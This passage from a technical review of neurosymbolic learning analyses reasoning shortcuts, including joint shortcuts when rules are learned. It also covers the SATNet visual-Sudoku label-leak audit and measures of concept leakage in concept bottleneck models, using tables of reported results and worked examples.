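| NeurASP, general addition rule | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
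| Matrix method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |

The sums rule out Takemura and Inoue's conclusion that Logic Tensor Networks, the Semantic Loss, DeepProbLog and DeepStochLog struggle to escape their initial shortcuts. A model with either shortcut reads 0 and 1 correctly, as the first two sums require, but gets 2, 3 and 4 wrong. The standard MNIST test set has 5,139 images of these five digits, including 980 zeros and 1,135 ones, so such a model should score about 41.2%. Both versions of NeurASP and the matrix method scored almost exactly that with four sums, so they probably did learn shortcuts.

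A network scores 19.1% if it gives the same answer for every image, either always 0 or always 4. DeepProbLog scored 0.2%, so it must have misread the zeros too, and then it could not have got 0 + 0 right. These figures suggest that training failed, or possibly that the experiment read out the digits incorrectly. Label accuracy would help show which happened, but the table reports only digit accuracy.

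The scores also look out of line with other experiments. On the even and odd digits, another task with most of its pairs missing, DeepProbLog had label F1 scores of 85.1% in the work of Marconato and colleagues and 94% in that of Bortolotti and colleagues. Its digits there were almost all wrong, but in that task a model can get the sums right while misreading every digit, which is impossible in MNIST-Half.

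The sum 0 + 2 = 2 eliminates all the wrong readings at once, because it fixes the 2 and therefore the 3 and the 4. Takemura and Inoue had expected the additional sums to eliminate them step by step. The later improvement of the matrix method, from 68.3% to 99.5%, therefore comes from better training, since the labels had already ruled out every wrong reading.

The way the rules are written also affects the comparison. The matrix rules, as printed, name a single pair for each sum. For example, if the sum is 5, the first image must be a 2 and the second a 3. Such a rule effectively labels both digits, which leaves no room for a shortcut. The paper describes the printed rules as illustrative, and the 41.1% score suggests that the rules actually used were looser, since with concept labels the model should have learned all five digits. For NeurASP, the researchers listed the permitted pairs, three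 for the sum 5 and three for the sum 6, whereas its general addition rule allows any two digits with the right total. With 0 + 2 = 2 added, NeurASP scored 97.4% with the listed pairs and 41.1% with the general rule on the same images. So part of what looks like resistance to shortcuts may come from how much the rules reveal about the digits.

Another of their tests separates shortcuts from failed training more clearly. The label is the remainder when the sum of two digits is divided by k. When k = 7, the digits 0 and 7 are interchangeable, as are 1 and 8, and 2 and 9. A network that learns the correct remainder of each digit and then picks arbitrarily among the digits that share it should have a digit accuracy of about k/10. The next table gives averages over ten runs with 25,600 training examples, rounded to whole percentages.

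| k | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from remainders | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| DeepProbLog | 9% | 29% | 39% | 12% | 56% | 71% | 79% | 90% | 3% |
| Matrix method | 10% | 13% | 30% | 10% | 46% | 54% | 62% | 64% | 10% |

Takemura and Inoue attribute the low scores at small k to ambiguous labels. That explains DeepProbLog's results at k = 3 and 4, where it learned about as much as the labels determine, but not its collapse at 2, 5 and 10, which all divide 10 evenly. For these values, if the network considers every value of the second digit equally likely, each remainder has probability 1/k however the network reads the first digit, so training doesn't change that reading. The same is true with the digits swapped. At 2 and 10, some of the low scores could still come from a shortcut, because adding half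 of k to every digit leaves the remainder of the sum unchanged. No such shift exists at 5, so the model most likely never began to learn.

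## When the rules are learned too: proofs and experiments

In those experiments, a programmer wrote the rules for every rule-based model except the concept bottleneck model. For many tasks nobody can write the rules in advance, so some models learn them from the same labels that train the perception network. The labels then have to determine both the concepts and the rules.

### How gradient descent picks a rule

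A rule is either part of a program or not, but gradient descent needs something it can change by small amounts. Most designs therefore keep a list of candidate rules and give each one a weight. Every candidate contributes to every prediction in proportion to its weight, and training shifts weight towards the candidates that lead to correct labels. Afterwards, a person can read off the rules with the highest weights.

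*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) describes an early version, differentiable inductive logic programming. The user supplies templates, and the system writes out every rule that fits them. Each rule has exactly two conditions, and two rules together define each new predicate, so the weights belong to pairs of rules. If one template produces three candidates and the other four, there are 12 pairs. A softmax turns their weights w into probabilities that add up to 1:

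probability of pair i = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

To make a prediction, the system starts from known facts with truth values between 0 and 1. It applies every pair of rules, averages the conclusions using these probabilities, and uses the formula a + b − ab to merge the result with what it has already derived. Keeping the larger of the two values instead made the gradients worse. After a fixed number of rounds, the system reads off the truth value of the answer. The facts are given as symbols, and training changes only the rule weights. However, the derivation uses smooth arithmetic throughout, so a perception network can supply the facts and learn along with the weights.

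Writing out every possible rule quickly becomes impractical, so *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Structured Examples* (2021) uses a beam search, which keeps only the most promising rules at each stage. A single softmax is also a poor fit when the right program needs several rules, because the weights of all the candidates must sum to 1 and those rules can't all have high weights. The system in *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023) therefore has a fixed number of slots, each with its own softmax over all the candidates, and combines the slots with a soft "or". With three candidates and two slots, the combined weights might be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, which keeps the first two rules.

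*Deep Symbolic Learning* (2022) replaces the list of rules with a truth table that gives an output for every combination of symbols. Its model learns the table and the perception network together and performs about as well as systems that are given the complete rules.

*LogicCBMs*, by Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, also learns rules, using a layer of logic units between the concepts and the labels of a concept bottleneck model. Each unit takes two concepts and learns a weight for each of 16 gates, including "and", "implies" and XOR. The gates are soft, so XOR, for example, becomes a + b − 2ab, which gives 0.74 for concept values of 0.9 and 0.2. The unit outputs the largest of its weighted gate values, and a linear layer adds up the units' outputs for each class. Training uses both concept and class labels.

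On CUB, a set of bird photographs, the gates raised accuracy from 75.2% for a standard concept bottleneck model to 81.1%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of everyday subjects, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 68.5%. Vemuri and colleagues also generated scenes from known formulas, such as "a sphere or a cone, but not both". Their model recovered all three of the formulas they report, so gradient descent can find the right rule when the concepts are labelled.

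The bird results are weaker evidence about rules. Pairing concepts at random worked as well as learning the pairs, a result Vemuri and colleagues attribute partly to redundancy in the layer. Many different sets of formulas therefore reach about the same accuracy, so high accuracy does not show which set is correct. One formula the model learned for the ringed kingfisher, that a spotted wing pattern implies black upper parts, is also true of every bird without spotted wings.

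### Two rules for the same frames

A constructed example shows how weighted rules can favour a shortcut. A driving model has two candidate rules, "stop if there is a pedestrian" and "stop if there is a zebra crossing". In the training data, every pedestrian is on a crossing. Crossings are easy to recognise, so on a typical "stop" frame the crossing rule gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, while the pedestrian rule gives it only 0.8. Both rules start with a weight of 0.5, so the model's probability of "stop" is

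p = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.895

Training increases log p. For a rule with weight w that assigns probability s to the right answer, the gradient on the rule's score (the number that goes into the softmax) is w(s − p)/p. This is +0.053 for the crossing rule and −0.053 for the pedestrian rule. The pedestrian rule gives the right answer, but it loses weight because the crossing rule assigns that answer a higher probability.

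The pedestrian detector receives a gradient of w/p, where w is the weight of the pedestrian rule. As the rule loses weight, the detector learns more slowly, which makes it harder for the rule to regain weight. The next table compares a fixed pedestrian rule with the learned mixture, at the start and after the crossing rule reaches a weight of 0.95. The detector's output stays at 0.8 throughout, and when there is no crossing, the crossing rule gives "stop" a probability of 0.01.

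| | Fixed rule | Learned rules, start | Learned rules, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the pedestrian rule | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Gradient reaching the pedestrian detector | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "stop", pedestrian on a crossing | 80% | 89.5% | 98% |
| Probability of "stop", pedestrian but no crossing | 80% | 40.5% | 5% |

A test on similar data would measure only the third row, which improves throughout. With a pedestrian in the road and no crossing, the final model has about a 5% probability of stopping.

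Training does not have to end there. If the detector improves fast enough to match the crossing rule's confidence, training stops pushing the weights. Counterexamples also have a large effect. At the start, one frame with a pedestrian and no crossing pushes the weights back as hard as nine ordinary frames push them forward. When the crossing rule's weight is 0.95, one such frame offsets about 82. If 5% of the "stop" frames were counterexamples and the detector stayed at 0.8, the crossing rule's weight would settle at about 0.75.

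### Which solutions count as correct

The crossing in this example is a spurious feature, but a model that learns its rules can go wrong without one. Bortolotti and colleagues describe such a model with two maps. As with fixed rules, α takes the true concept vector g to the vector that the network outputs. β takes that output vector to a label, and is now learned too. The model fits the data if β(α(g)) is the correct label for every g in the training set.

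Some pairs that fit are only harmless renamings of the correct one. If β* stands for the correct rules, a pair has the *intended semantics* when

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

where P reorders the concepts and ψ renames the values of each concept one to one. The second equation makes the rules undo both changes. Any other pair that fits the training data perfectly is a joint reasoning shortcut.

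One of their trained models gives an example of a harmless renaming. It learned to add two handwritten digits with only the sums as labels, and used its ten symbols as follows.

| Model's symbol | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit it stands for | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

In its learned table, symbols 0 and 0 give 8, and symbols 0 and 1 give 7. These entries are correct because symbol 0 stands for the digit 4 and symbol 1 stands for the digit 3. Anyone with some annotated digits can find this mapping by checking which symbol goes with each digit. Marconato and colleagues point out that this repair fails after concept collapse, because one symbol then stands for several digits and renaming it cannot separate them.

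When the rules are fixed and a programmer has named the concepts in advance, a network that swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" has a reasoning shortcut. Under the definition for learned rules, the same swap only reorders the concepts. The rule "stop if either is present" still holds after the swap, so the model has the intended semantics. Marconato and colleagues state in their overview that every reasoning shortcut can also be viewed as a joint one, but swaps like this are exceptions. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light has both kinds of shortcut.

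### Why there are more of them

The number of deterministic joint reasoning shortcuts is

Σ_(α, β) 1{β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data} − C

where C is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. The formula extends the count for fixed rules by letting the sum run over rules as well as readings. For k concepts with v values each, C is k! × (v!)^k, so two yes-or-no concepts give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

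The dashcam task is small enough that we can count the possible readings by hand. Suppose the training data cover all four combinations of pedestrian and red light, and the network can learn any map. A learned rule decides which of the four possible output vectors mean "stop". If s of them do, the network must send the one "go" situation to one of the other 4 − s vectors and each of the three "stop" situations to one of the s. That gives (4 − s) × s³ readings for each such rule.

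| Output vectors that mean "stop" | Possible rules | Readings that fit each rule | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 96 |
| 3 | 4 | 27 | 108 |

The total is 216 pairs. Eight are correct, which leaves 208 joint reasoning shortcuts, compared with 26 reasoning shortcuts when the rule is fixed.

To count shortcuts in larger tasks, Bortolotti and colleagues extended the software from their benchmark suite. They applied it to deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd, using only the first few digits and reading each one separately. Most of the counts are estimates from an approximate counter.

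| Digits in use | Shortcuts with fixed rules | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused rule entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 0–3 | 63 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 127 |
| 0–4 | 370 | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 1,400 |
| 0–5 | 2,980 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 17,400 |
| 0–6 | 25,600 | 8.1 × 10¹⁵ | 261,000 |
| 0–7 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

The claim that joint shortcuts vastly outnumber ordinary ones is based on the third column, which exaggerates the difference. With the digits 0 to 3, the rule table has 16 cells. A network that outputs only two symbols, one for even digits and one for odd, uses four of those cells. The other 12 can hold anything, so the third column counts the same behaviour 2¹² = 4,096 times, while the last column counts it once. By the last column's count, joint shortcuts are barely more numerous than ordinary ones in the smallest task and about 16 times as numerous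 in the largest.

### When the labels determine both parts

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if there are no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model with the highest possible likelihood has the intended semantics. The proof relies on the same assumptions as the guarantee for fixed rules, including extremality, which prevents a model from predicting a label with certainty by mixing concept vectors that lead to different labels.

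To prove this, suppose a network mixes a correct reading with one that does not fit the same rules. In at least one training situation, the second reading leads to a different label. The network then divides its probability between vectors with different labels, so by extremality it cannot give the right label probability 1, and its likelihood falls below the maximum.

Adding two digits from 0 to 9 meets the condition if the same network reads each digit separately and the training set covers all pairs. If the network gave two different digits a and b the same symbol, the rule table would receive the same input for a + a and a + b, so it would get at least one sum wrong. The network therefore needs a different symbol for each digit, and the sums then determine the whole table. Any symbol can still stand for any digit, as long as no two digits share one, but this is only a harmless renaming.

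Deep Symbolic Learning and DeepProbLog both satisfy extremality, but a concept bottleneck model with a softmax output satisfies it only approximately. Bortolotti and colleagues checked one such model trained on digit addition. The condition held for 95% of the pairs of concept vectors with different labels, and in the remaining 5% the excess probability was at most 0.0014.

### The parity task, with some pairs missing

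In the parity example by Bortolotti and colleagues, the network reduces each digit to 0 (even) or 1 (odd), and the learned rule subtracts the second value from the first.

| Pair | In training | Learned concepts | Correct label | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | yes | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| odd, odd | yes | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| odd, even | yes | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| even, odd | no | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |

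The wrong answer comes from the rule. The training data fill three of the four cells in the rule's table, and subtraction happens to give the wrong value for the fourth.

Recognising all ten digits perfectly would not resolve the fourth case. The rule table would have 100 cells, one for each ordered pair of digits, and the training data would determine 75 of them. The model could fill the other 25 with "odd" or "even" in 2²⁵ ways, about 34 million, and only one is correct. A preference for simple rules might lead the model to the correct one, but subtraction is also simple in this case.

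### What trained models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues trained six kinds of model on digit addition, which has no joint shortcuts, and on the parity of the sum, which has many. Both training sets contained all 100 pairs of digits, and every model read each digit separately. They gave DeepProbLog the rules, but the other models had to learn them. They gave none of the models concept labels.

They scored the concepts after finding the best one-to-one match between the model's symbols and the true digits. To score the rules, they translated the true digits into the model's symbols, fed those symbols to the rule layer and checked its answers. The table shows average F1 scores over five runs.

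| Model | Addition: labels | Addition: concepts | Addition: rules | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Parity: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rules given | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| The same, with probabilistic logic | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
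| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Ensemble of perception networks | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The contrast between the two tasks agrees with the theorem. On addition, the concept bottleneck model and Deep Symbolic Learning recovered the digits and the addition table almost perfectly from the sums alone. On parity, every model scored at least 0.90 on labels but none scored above 0.49 on concepts.

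The low parity scores suggest that some of the models learned only to tell even digits from odd. A network that outputs one symbol for even digits and another for odd can match only two of the ten digits. Each of those two gets an F1 score of one third, because four fifths of the images with that symbol show other digits. The average over all ten digits is 0.07, which is the score of both versions of Deep Symbolic Learning. Both also had a collapse of 0.80, equivalent to using two symbols out of ten.

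Their rule scores need a similar correction. With two symbols, the two versions use only four of the 100 cells in the rule table. If those four are right and the rest are random, the expected score is about 0.52. The two versions scored 0.52 and 0.50, so their rules were probably correct in the cells they used.

Whether such a model has a shortcut depends on which concepts it was meant to learn. If the intended concepts are "odd" and "even", it has solved the task properly. Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that several vocabularies may be valid for a task and that a coarser one may allow fewer shortcuts. The models clearly failed to learn digits, but predicting the parity labels did not require them to.

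The addition results also depended on a small extra term in the concept bottleneck model's training objective, which encouraged it to use its symbols evenly. Without this term, its label score was still 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its rule score to 0.37. The theorem covers only models at the maximum likelihood, and the model without the term fitted the data less well, so this result does not contradict it. But it shows that a model with a label score of 0.98 can be too far from the maximum likelihood for the guarantee to help. One likely explanation is leakage, since the network can pass information to the rule layer through intermediate probabilities as well as through its most probable symbol.

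On a third task, the models had to sort computer-generated scenes into three classes. One class, for example, was for scenes containing a small metal cube and a small sphere. Three models each scored 0.99 on labels and between 0.19 and 0.25 on concepts. The two that learned their rules scored 0.01 on those rules, far below what guessing would score. However, the rule score comes from 100 random combinations of object properties, many of them probably unlike any training scene, so it mainly shows that the rules did not carry over to new scenes.

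Bortolotti and colleagues report the same trend on real driving images, but the label scores were only 0.69 with given rules and 0.62 with learned ones. A joint reasoning shortcut fits the labels, so those models had not learned the task well enough to be examples of one.

### Right concepts, wrong rules

The strongest evidence that correct concepts are not enough comes from the parity task with missing pairs. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on the three kinds of pair in the example and tested it on the fourth. They varied concept supervision, which labelled the digits, and rule supervision, which fed the true digits directly to the rule layer along with the correct parity.

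| Concept supervision | Rule supervision | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, unseen pairs | Rules, familiar pairs | Rules, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| none | full | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| full | none | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| full | full | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Without help, the model was wrong on almost every pair of an even digit followed by an odd one. Since it could answer only "odd" or "even", it must have answered "even" for nearly all of these pairs. Full concept supervision raised the label score on unseen pairs only to 0.40, partly because the rule layer has separate weights for each combination of two digits, so what it learns about 3 + 4 does not carry over to 4 + 3.

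Rule supervision alone did not help. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest this is because the tasks allow ordinary reasoning shortcuts even when the rules are correct. That cannot fully explain the result here, because the order of two digits does not affect the parity of their sum. A network that assigns one symbol to each image and passes those symbols to correct rules would get the unseen pairs right if it got the training pairs right. Either the rule layer did not learn the rules it was shown, or the model got around them by giving symbols intermediate probabilities.

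With both kinds of supervision, the model labelled the unseen pairs almost perfectly, but its rules for those pairs scored only 0.69. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that the rule layer still lacks the intended semantics. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the label score of 0.97 that a network trained on labelled digits achieved on the same kind of pair. The rule score also varied widely across the five runs (±0.27), so their method of measurement may explain part of the gap.

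### Remedies that stop working

Several remedies for ordinary reasoning shortcuts work by ruling out wrong readings of the concepts, but some of those readings can fit the labels again when the rules are learned too. For example, the fixed rule 2A + B gives each combination of the yes-or-no concepts A and B its own label, so only the correct reading fits. If the model also learns the rule, the network can shuffle the four combinations in any of 4! = 24 ways, and the learned rule can undo each shuffle. Eight of the shuffles only reorder or rename the concepts. The other 16 mix the two concepts and are joint reasoning shortcuts.

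Training on several tasks has the same limit, because all 24 shuffles remain even with enough tasks to distinguish every combination. A reconstruction penalty doesn't remove any of them either. In the dashcam task, the penalty leaves five reasoning shortcuts when the rule is fixed, but 16 joint ones when the model learns the rule.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the remedies on a concept bottleneck model learning parity from all pairs. They labelled two more digits at a time until all ten had labels, and this concept supervision improved both the concepts and the rules. Adding a reconstruction penalty, an entropy term or contrastive learning brought no further benefit for either, even when they combined all three. Contrastive learning, which trains the network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts, did reduce concept collapse, but the model used more symbols without using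 them correctly.

When two concepts nearly always occur together, as in the example with pedestrians and crossings, the rule layer can use either of them, even if concept supervision labels both. Only frames that separate the two concepts, or direct information about the rules, can show which one matters.

### Rules from other sources

A faulty rule can also produce wrong concepts. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes cases in which a fixed program is slightly wrong, so that only false symbols lead to the right answer. In one puzzle about family relations, a large pretrained model identified the relations correctly, but the program derived the wrong answer from them. A network trained through the same program with Scallop, a neurosymbolic programming language, got the answer right by producing the false relation "Benjamin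 is the son of Timothy", an error that training on labels rewarded. A model that learns its rules will usually have imperfect ones early in training, so its perception network may also be pushed toward false symbols, although this example does not test that.

Language models can also write the rules, which avoids learning them by gradient descent. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) reports that when a language model writes rules from the class names without seeing any images, the rules refer to things that do not appear in the test images. It therefore extracts concepts from a sample of training images first and builds the rules from those. This ensures that the words in the rules describe something in the data, but the network's output for a word may still detect something else, and the rule may still be wrong.

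Marconato and colleagues see a related fault in language models that answer questions in several steps. Their example is a question about which city of the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born in. A model should first identify Tolkien and then find his birthplace, but it can also answer "Bloemfontein" just because the question mentions the Orange Free State. They compare this to a joint shortcut with correct concepts and wrong learned knowledge, but leave a precise connection to future research.

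Theoretical work in 2026 has concentrated on fixed rules. Takemura and colleagues analyze only systems with explicit rules, Xu assumes a fixed body of knowledge, and the matrix method of Takemura and Inoue starts from human-written rules. For learned rules, Marconato and colleagues report in their overview that no one yet knows how a small label error limits the errors in concepts and rules, or whether stronger remedies exist.

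Bortolotti and colleagues report a positive result from about the same time as their own experiments. Navita Goyal and colleagues proved in 2025 that a variant of the concept bottleneck model can recover the intended concepts from labels if its training also favours sparse solutions. This is an exception to the general pattern, and it depends on the preference for sparsity because the labels alone would not be enough.

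## Audits that found the answer did not come from the named concepts

Most of the experiments described so far used tasks that researchers had built to allow shortcuts. Other researchers have taken models with good published scores and tried to find out what produced those scores.

### A Sudoku solver that had learned its digits separately

In 2019, Po-Wei Wang and colleagues introduced SATNet, a layer that learns its own rules. It is a differentiable version of a MAXSAT solver, which looks for the true-or-false assignment that satisfies the most logical clauses, and training adjusts the clauses. They tested it on visual Sudoku, in which the model must complete a 9-by-9 grid of handwritten digits, with 0 for an empty cell. After training on 9,000 puzzles, SATNet and an image network together solved 63.2% of the test puzzles without being given the rules. The paper, which won an honorable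 mention for best paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, appeared to show that solved puzzles were enough to teach a model both the digits and the rules.

Chang, Flokas and colleagues found a flaw in SATNet's published code (*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, presented in 2020, cited here as 2023). The training loss covered all 81 cells, including the roughly 36 filled in at the start of each puzzle. SATNet passes those cells through unchanged, so for them the loss compared the image network's reading directly with the correct digit, which is concept supervision. When a puzzle is given as numbers instead of images, the filled-in cells always match and add nothing to the loss.

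Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss and trained each version ten times. The table shows the average share of test puzzles solved.

| Training loss | Puzzles as numbers | Puzzles as images |
|---|---|---|
| all cells, as published | 97.6% | 11.9% |
| empty cells only | 97.6% | 0% |

The first figure for images is far below 63.2% because eight of the ten runs failed completely even with the leaked digits. In the two that worked, the image network learned to read digits before the model solved any puzzles, and SATNet started to learn Sudoku only after that. Without the leak, the network never read digits better than chance.

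Marconato and colleagues list this audit among the early observations of reasoning shortcuts, but it doesn't fit their definition, because the corrected model solved no puzzles. In the successful runs with the leak, the model had learned the digits properly. The audit only removed the evidence that SATNet could learn digits from solved puzzles.

A second test by Chang and colleagues showed that training was fragile. The network takes an image of one digit and passes a symbol to SATNet, which only has to learn which label goes with each symbol, so any one-to-one code for the digits would work. With ordinary layers in place of SATNet, the model averaged 72.1% accuracy. With SATNet, it averaged 19.9% when both parts learned at the same rate and 96.3% when the image network learned a hundred times more slowly. The best configuration reached 99.1%, but every model they tried still failed at visual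 Sudoku.

Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, answered the audit with a method that solves the task without the leak. Their training data contain no labels for the given cells. First, a clustering network sorts the digit images into nine groups by appearance, and a smaller network learns to reproduce the groups. At this stage nobody knows which group contains the 3s. They then train SATNet on the groups, using a special loss to find the one-to-one match between groups and numerals that best explains the labels of the empty cells. Once the match is clear, they fix it and train the whole model in the ordinary way.

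This model solved 64.8% of the puzzles, compared with 66.5% for SATNet with the leak and 0% for SATNet without it. Topan and colleagues also traced the failed runs to problems in the implementation, including an error in the gradient code, so the audit's 11.9% understates how well SATNet can do with leaked digits. The 0% result still holds, because they reproduced it with the corrected code.

The new model's answers do seem to come from the digits it reads. It read 98.9% of the given cells correctly, so with 36.2 given cells per puzzle, it would read about 67% of puzzles without a mistake. SATNet solves 96.6% of puzzles supplied as numbers. Multiplying the two figures gives about 65%, almost exactly the measured accuracy.

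However, to ground its symbols, the method relies on handwritten digits of the same kind looking alike. It needs clustering that is about 88% accurate, and four of ten clustering runs fell short. It also needs exactly one cluster per symbol, which suits digits but would be harder to arrange for a concept like "pedestrian".

### Extra information in the decimals

A concept bottleneck model usually learns from concept labels, so its concepts tend to be accurate. Its concept scores can still leak other information, because the rule layer receives values between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers. In a constructed version of the dashcam example, the score for "red light" also carries information about pedestrians.

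| In the frame | Score for "red light" | Score rounded to yes or no | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | no | go |
| pedestrian only | 0.40 | no | stop |
| red light only | 0.80 | yes | stop |
| both | 0.95 | yes | stop |

The rounded scores are right in every row, so concept accuracy is 100%. But a rule layer that stops whenever the red-light score is above 0.2 also makes every decision correctly, without using the pedestrian concept. If a person sees the red-light score of 0.40, notices that there is no red light and corrects the score to 0, the car drives on towards the pedestrian.

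Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained models on a task with the same "or" rule. When the training objective gave the concept labels little weight, the scores for the first concept followed the label more closely than the concept. To measure this, they define concepts-task leakage (CTL) for each concept as

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

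where c is the true concept, ĉ is the model's score for it and y is the label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is the amount by which knowing the concept or the score reduces it. In the table, if the four kinds of frame are equally common, knowing whether there is a red light removes 38% of the uncertainty about the decision. The score removes all of it, so CTL is 0.62. A companion measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares what two predicted concepts reveal about each other with what the true concepts reveal.

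The faulty network that reports every pedestrian as a red light has the same CTL for "red light", 0.62, even though it outputs only yes-or-no answers. Concept accuracy reveals the fault in that network but not in the one in the table above.

Parisini and colleagues exposed the problem by replacing all the predicted concepts with the true ones and measuring how far label accuracy fell below that of a rule layer trained on true concepts. They chose pairs of models with nearly identical scores. "Raw" models pass on unbounded scores instead of probabilities, and λ is the weight of the concept labels in training.

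| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| TabularToy | raw, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | raw, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites | raw, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
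| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

Both models in the last pair score perfectly on the usual measures, but one loses about two thirds of its accuracy when its concepts are replaced with the correct values.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest for photographs of skin lesions, where CTL accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between models. Putting more weight on the concept labels reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight interfered with learning the task label.

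Leakage can also arise because the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the list has no concept for this. The model can improve its recommendations by encoding information about spread in the tumour grade score. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the grade.

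### Other tests for leakage, and recent measurements

Leakage is obvious when a model predicts well from concepts that are unrelated to the final label. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes datasets in which the concept labels contain no information about the final label. Models that passed on soft concept scores still classified these data with high accuracy. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

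*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a similar test to ordinary data by shuffling the concept labels among the training examples and retraining each model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the answer, so high accuracy after retraining must come from another source. The paper reports strong leakage in the label-free concept bottleneck model, which doesn't need hand-made concept labels, and no sign of leakage in its own model.

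*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that does not require retraining the model. The test ranks the concepts by how strongly they correlate with the label, then trains two simple classifiers on the least relevant ones, one using their true values and the other using the model's predictions. If the second classifier does better, the predictions contain information that the concepts do not.

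CTL has since become more widely used, including in the benchmark *CBM-Bench* (November 2026). *Measuring What Matters* (June 2026) reports both leakage scores for four designs, with one training run per design.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

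The energy-based model has almost no measured leakage because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain its answers. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model's decision depends on the concepts.

The intervention test can also miss leakage. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, see some corrected concepts during training. Parisini and colleagues found that those with more leakage can respond better to corrections. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) proposed another information-based measure of leakage and found, mainly on synthetic data, that its stability varied with the classifier used to compute it.

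Parisini and colleagues treat models with yes-or-no concepts as free of leakage by construction, provided that the perception network trains on concept labels alone. That condition matters because a network that also trains on the final label can encode information in its pattern of yes-or-no errors, as the faulty dashcam network does. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the concepts take.

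Training the two parts separately does not guarantee that a concept detector relies on the right features, either. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used heat maps to examine concept models trained on photographs of birds. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened even in models whose perception network was trained without species labels, so label leakage cannot be the cause. A more likely cause is an ordinary shortcut within the perception network, because birds of one species share most of their features and the network can infer leg color from the body.

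Some researchers see leakage as useful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting the label predictor to the concepts alone can substantially reduce its accuracy. *Promises and Pitfalls* recommends comparing how well soft and hard concepts predict the label. If soft concepts do much better, the list of concepts probably lacks something important. Leakage is therefore worth measuring, but if a model keeps it, its concepts still can't serve as the explanation for its answers.

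### The right objects, chosen for the wrong colour

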